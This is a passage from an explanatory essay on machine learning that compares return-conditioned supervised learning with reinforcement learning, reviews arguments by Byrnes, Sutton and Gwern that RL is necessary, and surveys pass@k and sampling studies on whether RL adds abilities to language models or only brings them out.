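Asking for 6 would solve this case if the developer knew that 6 was the best reliable result. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no request works. One action succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 10% of the time, but the policy that produced the dataset chose the good action only one time in ten. Successes then come equally from both actions ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$), so a model asked for success picks each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%. Fresh data would help here, because after one more round of sampling and training the model would choose the good action 90% of the time, whereas in the first case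 more rounds of asking for 10 would produce more gambling.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proved that a model can consistently reach a requested result if and only if knowing the result gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the model's actions. The label 10 fails this test because the gamble wins in every attempt with that label.

Paster and colleagues' fix, ESPER, labels each attempt with an average return instead of its own return, which may reflect luck. One network sorts the attempts into groups, and training penalises it if knowing an attempt's group helps a second network predict chance events. A third network estimates each group's average return, and the policy trains on those averages. In the worked case, all the gambles would get the label 1 and all the safe actions the label 6, so a policy asked for the highest label would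 choose the safe action. They tested ESPER on the puzzle game 2048, Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and a gambling task they designed. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The repair works, but its labels are now estimates of expected return, which is what value-based RL methods learn. Schmidhuber had already proposed such labels in 2019. For cases where the next situation also depends on chance, he suggested estimating them by dynamic programming, and acknowledged that this meant adopting central parts of traditional RL.

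### Joining parts of different attempts

Dynamic programming computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. It can therefore combine the first half of one attempt with the second half of another, which return conditioning on a fixed dataset generally cannot do.

An example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows the difference with only three states, A, B and C. Each attempt starts at A or B, and C can be reached from both. At C, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the data, every attempt from B went to C and took the action with reward 1. Half the attempts from A went to C and took the action with reward 0, and the other half stopped before reaching C and got no reward.

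Dynamic programming works backwards from the end. The best action at C gives a reward of 1, so C is worth 1. Going from A to C is then also worth 1, and stopping at A is worth 0, so the best plan from A is to go to C and take the rewarded action. No attempt in the data did this. Return conditioning learns only from whole attempts, and every attempt that began at A has the label 0, so no example in the data favours going to C over stopping when the model is asked for a return of 1 at A. A model that reads the whole history, as the Decision Transformer does, also has difficulty at C, because it has never seen the rewarded action follow a start at A.

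*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a failure to generalise to new combinations. The model has seen the start and the goal, but never in the same attempt, and even infinitely many attempts from the same sources would not include both. Some earlier experiments seemed to show supervised methods joining parts of different attempts, but Ghugare and colleagues found that the standard datasets for testing this already contained the supposedly new combinations of start and goal. On datasets they rebuilt to exclude those combinations, the Decision Transformer and a similar method failed even with abundant data.

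They also proposed a remedy that stays within supervised learning. When two attempts pass close to the same point, the developer relabels the early part of one with a goal that the other reached later. In the example, an attempt that went from A to C would get the extra label "on the way to the payment". This improved results by up to 2.5 times across ten environments, but it requires a way to measure which situations are close. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead conditions the model on the highest value it could get from each situation, a quantity used in value-based RL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls the difficulty of joining attempts "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

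This limitation is a weaker argument for RL in language models than it seems, because GRPO doesn't do dynamic programming either. It gives every token in an attempt the same score, and gets around the problem by making new attempts. A model that sometimes goes from A to C, and has learned what to do at C from attempts that started at B, will eventually reach the reward from A and train on that attempt. Return conditioning can do this too if it keeps collecting new data.

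### Conditions for finding the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning does find the best policy under three conditions. The environment must be deterministic after the starting situation, the data must include attempts that achieve the best possible return from each start, and the developer must ask for exactly that return. (The request also has to shrink by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.)

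Their bound shows how much a little chance can matter. Let $H$ be the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, let $\alpha$ be the share of the data that achieves the requested return, and let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome. The return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

With ten steps and 1% of the data achieving the requested return, the shortfall is at most about 0.1 if $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000. If $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000, the bound is 10.2, which is useless because the highest possible return is 10. The shortfall is smaller than the bound in most environments, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples where it is within a constant factor of the bound.

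Coverage can fail even when the environment has no randomness. In one of their examples, a good route offers 1 point per step and a poor route offers half a point, but the policy that generated the data collected the reward only 10% of the time on the good route and 50% of the time on the poor one. A total of 3 points is then about 16 times more likely on the poor route, so a model asked for 3 points takes that route. The model can identify the good route only when asked for more points than the poor route can yield, and with 20 steps, fewer than one attempt in ten billion earns that many. Dynamic programming only needs data that includes each individual step.

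Their experiments followed the same pattern. When the dataset consisted of random walks and a ring of penalties surrounded the reward zone, the conditioned methods never learned to get a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose smoothly toward the zone. The conditioned methods could also beat dynamic programming when the dataset was small but good, such as 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. Dynamic programming improved when given 5,000 demonstrations from an expert policy.

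### Requests beyond the data

The formula for the conditioned policy is undefined for a return that never occurred, because it divides zero by zero. The model's behavior then depends on how the network extrapolates, which it sometimes does well. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a learner that hits a ball a few times at different strengths and can then infer that more speed takes more force. Chen and colleagues found that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the Decision Transformer could exceed the best score in its data when conditioned on a higher one.

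However, nothing in the training makes this happen. In the gambling case, no action corresponds to a label of 12, but the network would still output an action. Kumar and colleagues wrote that their method relies on "generalization and random chance" to find better attempts than those it has, and they expected exploration to be one of its main difficulties. Srivastava and colleagues therefore asked for only slightly more than before, choosing a target between the average of the best attempts and one standard deviation above it.

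Given these modest requests, the model occasionally does better than before. The improved attempt is added to the data, labelled with the score it actually got, and the next request can be for a higher score. Each training step is ordinary supervised learning, but the whole process is trial and error guided by scores. Only the version with a fixed dataset avoids trial and error, and it needs a lucky extrapolation to do better than its data.

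### What changes with language models

Most of the evidence above comes from small networks playing games or controlling simulated robots. The luck problem disappears when a language model writes one program for a fixed test suite. The model chooses tokens randomly, but the finished program gets the same score every time it is tested, so it can't pass by luck. The problem remains when the model deals with people or changing websites, or when the same work can get different results from the tests or the judge.

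Return conditioning has the same coverage problem as rejection sampling, because an exercise that the base model rarely solves yields few examples labelled "passes". With unlimited data the two methods have the same target, so any advantage of return conditioning must come from generalisation.

Large models might differ here. "Passes" means much the same thing on every exercise, so a model that has seen passing and failing programs for 100,000 exercises could learn what separates them and apply it to an exercise that no attempt has solved. The Breakout result supports this on a small scale. Pretraining also gives a language model many more ways to combine what it knows than a network trained on one game has. But Ghugare and colleagues point out that the guarantees of supervised learning only cover new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes requests for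 results beyond those in the data.

Labels can also be written comments, which can carry more information than a number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce responses conditioned on written comments about them. The idea came from image generators, which can draw combinations that no caption in their training data described. Similarly, a model trained on programs labeled "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might respond sensibly to a request for one that is correct and fast, even if its data included no such program. This request would have a better chance of success than asking for a score higher than any in the data, because the model has already learned what each word means.

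*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups this work with methods that keep the full text of a critique instead of reducing it to a score. Some of these methods train a model on a problem, a critique of a first answer and the corrected answer. The survey warns that models trained this way may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. A developer could add quality labels as early as pretraining, which also has uses in safety, but a label can only elicit outputs that the model has some way to produce. The 2025 method starts with a fixed set of responses and comments, then uses online training to improve the model further.

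## The case that reinforcement learning is necessary

A label such as "passes" can only bring out programs that a model can produce. People who think RL is necessary believe that labels can't bring out some important abilities, and that a system can gain these only by trying things and finding out how well they worked.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued since about 2020 that supervised and self-supervised learning "will only get you so far". He uses "reinforcement learning" to mean any learning in which outputs can be better or worse, but nobody can say, even afterwards, exactly what a given output should have been. The system therefore has to explore, trying new actions while also using the ones that already work. Writing proofs, designing chips and founding companies are problems of this kind. Pretraining doesn't fit the definition because the text supplies the right next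 token.

Byrnes shares the conclusion with two RL researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton, and the essayist Gwern supports it from another direction. Together their arguments have four premises:

1. For some abilities at or above the human level, no examples exist and people cannot write them. If so, RL is necessary for making the data, even if supervised learning could then copy the result.
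2. Predicting text does not give a system goals in the world, whereas reward does. If so, RL is necessary in principle, because no amount of text would be enough.
3. Human-level ability includes learning that goes on after training, and a model cannot acquire this by imitation. This too would make RL necessary in principle, provided that the later learning has to be RL.
4. A system that chooses its own actions and data learns much more from the same effort. If so, RL is necessary at a reasonable cost.

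The conclusion is that an AI able to match or surpass people across the board has to learn by acting and receiving scores.

### Abilities without examples

In 2025 a critic proposed to Byrnes a method much like return conditioning. It labels attempts "good" or "bad" using whatever rater the RL would have used. The critic said that if RL is necessary, then either this method fails or only RL can produce the attempts it starts from.

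Byrnes answered that no collection of past attempts contains an original plan, because nobody has tried it before. His example is an AI that thinks up an original business, founds it and builds it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

But RL learns from repeated attempts at a task, and some tasks can't be repeated. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel writes that a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding task in identical sandboxes, but cannot replay the founding of a company a thousand times. It may also take years to find out whether the company succeeded. AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will carry over to such work, and Patel calls this an open empirical question.

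Byrnes replies that people manage it. Jeff Bezos, for example, had not practised on other companies before he founded Amazon. Byrnes thinks the RL happened inside Bezos's head, because a brain judges each of the billion or so ideas it has in a lifetime as promising or not, and so learns to have better ones. No human labeler could keep up with that many thoughts or make sense of them from outside. The argument supports a kind of RL that nobody has yet built at scale, and it depends on Byrnes's theory of how brains learn. It gives much less support to the claim that today's RL on coding and mathematics is the way to human-level AI.

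He also proposed a smaller challenge, a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. The only way he could think of to get superhuman play with a few person-years of work was to have a program learn by playing itself. Another commenter pointed out that a chess engine from before 2017 could also play it at a superhuman level. A programmer would edit the rules and perhaps lower the values of the two pieces, and the engine would find strong moves by searching. Byrnes conceded that it was a bad example. Superhuman performance doesn't require RL where the rules are exact and a computer can search through their consequences quickly, but founding a company meets neither condition.

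Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the same argument about AI as a whole. They expect new agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They claim that what AI can learn from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" in fields such as science, mathematics and programming (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Silver repeated the view in an April 2026 interview with WIRED, according to *The Shape of the Ask* (2026).

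The claim combines two limits. One is that developers will run out of good human text, which is a matter of supply and cost. The other is that no amount of human text can take a model beyond human ability.

The second limit is uncertain, because predicting what people write may take more ability than those people have. Suppose a programmer runs a program and posts the code with its output. A model predicting that output can't run the program, so to do well it must work out what the code does without running it. Pretraining therefore rewards an ability that the programmer may have lacked.

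However, a model can have an ability without showing it. When the same model continues a forum thread by a careless programmer, the most accurate continuation is another careless program. The developer still needs a way to get the model to use its full ability, and the next section covers whether RL does more than this. The reply also holds only if training gets that far. A model can lower its loss by learning many easier regularities first, and it may never learn to trace a long program.

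The premise is weaker for human-level abilities, since people who have these abilities could in principle demonstrate them. But there is often no record of how they did it. Byrnes notes that founders cannot write down every thought, and that many thoughts are not in words.

### Whether prediction can supply a goal

Sutton also objects to the objective used to train language models. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that these models have no goals concerning the world outside the text and no ground truth about which action is right. In lecture slides posted by the Deep RL Course, he presents reward as the way to define goals in terms of experience. He also quotes the claim, from a 2021 paper he wrote with Silver and others, that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

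A base model is trained against a ground truth, the next token, but this shows only what a person wrote, not whether the person's plan worked. If an engineer posts a repair that later fails, the model still scores well in training for predicting the post accurately.

Byrnes agrees with Sutton that RL is needed, but gives a reason to doubt this premise. In the discussion of his *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he observes that a base model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. Once the model can use tools, such predictions can turn into actions that pursue a goal, even though they came from human text. With return conditioning, the goal is instead the result that the developer requests. A system can therefore act toward a goal without having learned from reward. But where the human record is of little help, how well the system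 pursues its goal again depends on the missing examples.

### Learning that goes on after training

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current systems lack this ability because their weights (the parameters set in training) stay fixed during use. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that systems cannot acquire it through imitation.

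Byrnes imagines an RL system that learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, going from random play to skilled play. A developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the system's moves throughout this process, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the levels of play in its training data. He does not expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies outside that data, as the RL system could.

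Byrnes argues that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would search every possible program, find the one that matches the RL system's learning algorithm, and run it. Training a transformer only finds the weights that best fit the data. Once those weights are frozen, the transformer can keep up with the RL system only by reproducing the effect of millions of changes to that system's weights. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to learn what those changes lead to is to make them, which means running the original algorithm instead of imitating it.

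The first section's proof that a student can match any policy assumes that the student is large enough. A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a system that keeps learning is formally a policy too. Byrnes denies that any practical transformer is large enough to represent such a policy over a long enough time.

One objection is that a language model can write notes to itself. A single pass through the network allows only as many sequential steps as the network has layers, but each token the model writes becomes input to later passes, so the steps can add up. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a model is trained on data with everything related to linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read at one time. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To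 understand eigenvectors, he argues, it would first have to understand matrices, and do so again at each new token, because its weights have not changed. Writing notes would not solve this, because the model would find them as unintelligible as the textbooks.

His opponent in that discussion thought that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it could understand them immediately in later passes. He expected it to learn this through RL. This may answer the objection to the frozen model, but it still relies on RL. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as the whole of linear algebra, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts.

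In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on the full histories of RL systems as they improve. The transformer then appears to improve at new tasks with its weights frozen. If this works, a supervised model can learn how to explore from records of exploration. Byrnes thinks the evidence is misleading, because the transformer may simply have learned the winning strategy from the histories. It would then reach a high score faster than the RL system did, without having learned how to learn.

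In the best counterexample in the discussion, a reader trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training records ran for 50 steps, and the reader reported that the network kept learning successfully until step 100. So imitating a learner is possible when the learner only has to keep a few running averages, but Byrnes's claim is about learners with millions of adjustable weights. Even a success at that scale would leave open where the training records come from, since in algorithm distillation they come from RL.

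Even if Byrnes is right about frozen transformers, it doesn't follow that RL is necessary. As another commenter pointed out, a limit on what a fixed network can compute applies however the network was trained, including by RL. The argument supports changing the weights during use, which a developer could do by supervised learning, for example by fine-tuning a model every night on corrections its users wrote that day. Patel also wants learning on the job to change the weights, partly because a store of text that grows with every user would become unmanageable. His objections to relying on today's simulated tasks also apply to much of today's RL.

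### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that RL's advantage comes from letting a system choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect. The essay concludes that systems that act will be better even at answering questions than systems that only answer questions.

Choosing which questions to ask can greatly reduce how many a learner needs. Suppose a cutoff lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and each question reveals whether a given number is above or below it. A learner needs about 1,000 questions to locate the cutoff to within about a thousandth if the numbers are chosen at random, but only 10 if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range. In general, the number of questions needed for an error of $\epsilon$ falls from roughly $1/\epsilon$ to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

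This method, active learning, is not RL by Byrnes's definition, because each question gets a correct answer. Human developers can also choose the questions, as Microsoft AI did when it selected problems by how often its model solved them. So the example shows that well-chosen data is valuable, but not whether a score must determine the choice.

Gwern's other example, a robot arm learning to grip objects, is closer to RL. An arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to copy. A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each shows how much learning from one's own attempts can help. After every attempt, the learner finds out how many dials were right before the first wrong one. A learner that keeps the correct dials and changes the next one opens the lock in at most about 200 attempts. In a fixed record of random attempts,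 only one in $10^{19}$ gets the first 19 dials right, so the record contains practically no information about the last dial.

The gain depends on partial credit. If the lock shows only whether it opened, the learner that chooses its attempts does little better than the one with the random record. Gwern makes the same point about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where a learner that explores at random gains essentially nothing from being able to choose its actions. Random attempts are also unlike the data developers normally use for supervised learning. If someone who knows the combination writes it down, one example is enough. Gwern accepts that human games are far better training data for a Go program than random positions, but adds that AlphaGo needed self-play to go from professional to superhuman strength.

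Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as passive systems. An agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent can do anything the best passive system can. This holds for the best possible systems, but a real agent has to learn when acting is useless, and Gwern specifies that it needs enough data to do so. He calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", which fits the current practice of starting RL from a pretrained model.

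### How much of the dispute is about the word

The learner at the lock keeps its best attempt and varies it. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning does much the same with programs, and every update is ordinary supervised learning. The table shows how Byrnes's three features apply to the methods described so far.

| Method | Are outputs scored? | Is the right output unknown? | Does the system explore? |
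|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | No | No | No |
| SFT on a programmer's solutions | No | No | No |
| Return conditioning on a fixed record | Yes | Yes | No |
| RFT, one round | Yes | Yes | Once |
| RFT, many rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best outputs may say they didn't use RL, but by Byrnes's definition they did. They and Byrnes can agree on every step of the procedure and on the model it produces, and differ only on whether to call it RL.

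Byrnes goes further in a footnote. If one company trains a model by RL and publishes the model's reasoning, and another company fine-tunes a model on that text, he counts the second company's training as RL for his purposes because of where its data came from, though he grants that its structure is imitation. Gwern uses the term even more broadly. He describes imitation as a form of RL on a fixed batch of data, and holds that every sufficiently hard problem becomes an RL problem. If the term covers that much, "RL is necessary" is nearly true by definition and no longer distinguishes one way of building AI from another.

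Even with an agreed definition of RL, critics who worry about its safety would still disagree with Byrnes. They want a dataset that people can inspect before training, with no loop in which scores decide what the model sees next. Byrnes thinks the most capable systems will need such a loop, and he links it to danger because it is hard to predict what a system will do when nobody specified the right outputs. The danger depends more on how much freedom the loop gives the system than on whether the loop is called RL. For example, a program that explores only legal chess moves can surprise its designers only by how it plays chess.

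### What would count against the view

Two of the tests Byrnes discusses could be run now, though one would be expensive. In the linear-algebra test, a developer would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then see whether it could extend the subject from textbooks alone. Success would refute his claim that real understanding has to be in the weights. It would also bear on whether RL is necessary, but only if the model had been trained without RL, since otherwise the RL might explain the result.

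The easier test is to record an RL system as it learns a game, stop recording well before it reaches its best play, train a transformer on the record, and let the transformer continue playing the same game. If the transformer kept improving beyond anything in the record, using strategies the RL system had not yet found when the recording stopped, it would have learned how to learn. Byrnes says the papers he has examined do not report this result, which he takes as a sign that their methods cannot produce it.

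The most direct evidence against the premise about missing examples would be a model that was trained only on human text and demonstrations and outperformed the best people at open-ended work, such as research that opens a new field. Its developer would have to exclude text from RL-trained models and could not select the model's outputs by score. A fair test of Gwern's premise would compare a fixed dataset chosen by people with data the system chose for itself, with the same spending on each.

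## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

On the elicitation view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later training gets the model to use them. For example, when a base model continues a careless programmer's forum thread, it writes a careless program even if it could write a correct one. On this view, RL mainly fixes this problem.

Jakub Pachocki takes this view in OpenAI's post on pretraining loss, where he separates creating an AI, whose abilities are hard to predict, from the "targeted elicitation" that follows. Outside OpenAI, Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, while SFT and RL give it access to that knowledge.

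One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning could replace RL if RL only makes more likely what the base model already writes occasionally, but one round is not enough if RL leads to outputs that the base model would not write in any feasible number of attempts.

Whether RL adds abilities depends on how rare success has to be before we say that a model lacks an ability, and researchers use different thresholds. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so RL can't produce anything that the base model could never have written. But if the base model gives each token of some 500-token program a probability of one half, it will write that program only about once in $10^{150}$ attempts.

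### Abilities at each level of loss

Pachocki's evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. He links the fall in their log-perplexity on the company's internal code to the abilities that appeared as it fell.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
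| About 0.76 | A model OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | "Groundbreaking" results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further abilities that he says he can't predict |

Pachocki's best example is GPT-4, which could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). He says this motivated OpenAI to develop the ability further, which led to modern reasoning models. In this case, later training strengthened an existing ability.

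The mathematical results are harder to interpret. They came from a model with a better base than its predecessors, but Pachocki does not say how that base would have done on the same problems without further training. The newsletter thezvi accepts his account of the results but doubts that it shows what caused them, because almost everything else about the models has improved along with loss and mathematical ability.

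### Letting the base model try many times

A more direct test gives the base model many attempts at each problem and measures pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models trained by RL with verifiable rewards, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families, with their base models on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

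A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After RL, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2% of the problems on average and the RL-trained model solves 54%. From 46 attempts onward, the base model solves more, and at 128 attempts it solves about 92%, compared with 60% for the RL-trained model.

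RL can narrow the range of solutions a model finds because it raises the probability of whatever has succeeded. Since probabilities must sum to one, other approaches become less likely, including some that would have solved a different problem. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions within their existing range, but had often narrowed that range.

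Distillation, by contrast, enabled a student model to solve problems that its base model did not solve even with many attempts. The student was fine-tuned on reasoning from a stronger model. In this comparison, supervised training added more than RL did, though the stronger model had learned to reason through RL.

### Lucky guesses and reliable answers

Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is, because the model gets many chances to guess. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A model that guesses sensibly does better. An RL-trained model tends to repeat the same answer, so it is right by luck less often.

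Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found that the base model had reached a correct answer through valid reasoning at least once. Guessing is also a poor explanation for their programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Luck inflates some of the base models' scores at large $k$, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

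A different problem is that success in one of 100 attempts is often of little use. Someone who asks for a program usually wants one that works. In the meeting-room exercise, the tests can pick out the good program from 100 attempts. For a business plan or a legal argument, there may be no such check, leaving the user unable to tell which of the 100 answers is right.

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the job about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the job 82% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model now usually completes a job that it almost never completed before. Whether RL "adds" an ability therefore depends partly on the length of the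 task being measured, and much of the work that people want from AI consists of long chains of steps.

### Problems that the starting model never solves

RL might also look weak in these tests because the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, argued in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped after a few hundred steps, before the model had time to explore. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A KL penalty kept the model close to a reference policy. They periodically replaced that reference with a recent version of the model so that the penalty wouldn't keep the model near its starting point.

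The trained model beat the starting model at large $k$ on many tasks. On some of these, the starting model failed every attempt while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tasks where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large $k$ stayed level or fell, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

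Failure in every attempt doesn't prove that an ability was absent. After 256 failures, we can be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 1.2%, but it could still be one in a thousand. DeepSeek had also distilled the starting model by fine-tuning it on reasoning samples curated with R1, so it already had reasoning habits that came from RL in another model. The experiment therefore shows what long RL can add to a reasoning model, but is weaker evidence of what it can add to a plain base model.

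Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by inventing skills that the model could not have seen before. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* uses small functions that change strings of letters and have meaningless names. If one function doubles every letter and another reverses the string, applying them in that order turns "ab" into "aabb" and then "bbaa".

In the first stage of the experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave the model the definition of each function and taught it to apply the functions by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers. In the second, they gave it only the names of the functions and an input string, and used RL to reward it for the right final output.

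After RL on combinations of two functions, the model could solve deeper combinations that it had never practised. Neither RL on single functions nor rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the combined problems produced this ability. The ability also carried over to a different kind of puzzle if the model had already learned that puzzle's basic operations.

Twenty-five functions give 625 ordered pairs, 15,625 triples and 390,625 chains of four, so covering them all with examples would take a lot of data. A model that learns how to combine functions in general can handle chains that appear in no dataset. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k studies missed such gains because they used problems that the base model could already solve in a few attempts. As in those studies, the gap between the models closed on their easy problems as $k$ grew, but RL's advantage increased on the hard combinations.

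Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that RL can add a skill, because the experimenters controlled what the model knew beforehand. But the task is artificial, and the new skill combines parts the model already knew. A proponent of the elicitation view could reply that pretraining had already taught the model to follow one instruction after another, and that RL got it to do this with the new functions. The disagreement is then over whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability, and a standard that excluded such combinations would also exclude most human inventions.

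### Getting similar scores without training

If RL brings out what a base model already has, another method might do the same without changing the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, kept the base model fixed and changed only how they drew answers from it. They used no verifier and no reward. Their target is the power distribution,

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^\alpha,$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of the whole answer $y$. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

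Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, does something similar one token at a time, but the results can differ. Suppose an answer can start with either of two tokens. The first has a probability of 60% and leads to three different answers, each with an overall probability of 20%. The second has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same answer. Raising the two tokens' probabilities to the fourth power makes the model pick the first token 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power makes it pick the second token 84% of the time, because that token's single answer is more likely than any of the other three. Karan and Du suggest that using the probabilities of whole answers helps with reasoning, where some early choices look likely but lead to many weak continuations.

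The power distribution can't be computed directly because there are too many possible answers, so the sampling procedure approximates it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method. The model writes a draft, then the procedure picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. If the new version is more probable under the base model, it usually replaces the old one. A less probable version sometimes replaces it too. After many such rewrites, the drafts are close to samples from the power distribution.

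The sampling method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%, but it generated nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. The same model scored 78.5% after GRPO training on mathematics. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, which was outside that training, the sampling method scored 57.3% and the GRPO model scored 53.7%.

The formula for the optimum of RL with a KL penalty helps explain this result. That optimum is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, $r(y) = \log \pi_0(y)$, and $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$, then

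$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log \pi_0(y)} = \pi_0(y)^\alpha.$$

So RL would move the model toward the power distribution if it rewarded the model for its own confidence. Much of GRPO's improvement on these benchmarks didn't require new information about which answers were right, because the base model already gave correct answers higher probability.

This can't work where the model is confidently wrong. If a base model gives the careless meeting-room program three times the probability of a correct one, setting $\alpha$ to 4 makes it 81 times as probable. RL with a test suite would instead make the correct program more probable, because the tests add information that the model's probabilities lack. Karan and Du's results are strong evidence that RL elicits existing ability on familiar school mathematics and short programs, but weaker evidence about problems where the typical human answer is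 mistaken or no human answer exists.

### When reinforcement learning fails to start

RL needs some successes to learn from, so it depends on what the base model can already do. DeepSeek could train R1-Zero without worked examples because its base model already solved some of the AIME problems. The same approach can fail on less familiar tasks.

Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe such a failure in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*. They wanted small Qwen3 models to read documents and record the facts in a database as triples, such as a footballer, the relation "football club" and the club's name. The models then had to answer questions by looking up facts in the database, often several in a row. The reward for an answer measured how many words it shared with the correct one, and the reward for a database was the average reward of the answers that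 relied on it.

Applying RL directly to the base model did not work. The model struggled to write valid database queries, even with a prompt designed for the purpose and extra reward for using the right format. Its reward collapsed, and it stopped using the database and went back to answering from memory. Noonan and colleagues say this happened because the task was too far outside what the base model had learned.

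The reward may also have contributed, because it depended mainly on the final answer and the model could earn it by answering from memory. A model that can rarely write a valid query but sometimes knows the answer gets more reward by ignoring the database. RL then reinforces recall, which the model is already capable of, and the model never learns to query the database.

Noonan and colleagues solved the problem with supervised learning. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write 6,000 examples of building and using a database, and fine-tuned the small models on them. RL then raised the average score over four sets of questions from 36.2% to 41.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 36.8% to 46.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model. When RL began from an early point in the fine-tuning, scores started lower but ended at about the same level, so a short supervised stage was enough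 to make RL possible.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained with RL, but people could have written such examples, since the main difficulty was an unfamiliar procedure. Noonan and colleagues expect that larger base models with better prompts might depend less on a supervised start.

### Similar pretraining loss, different scores

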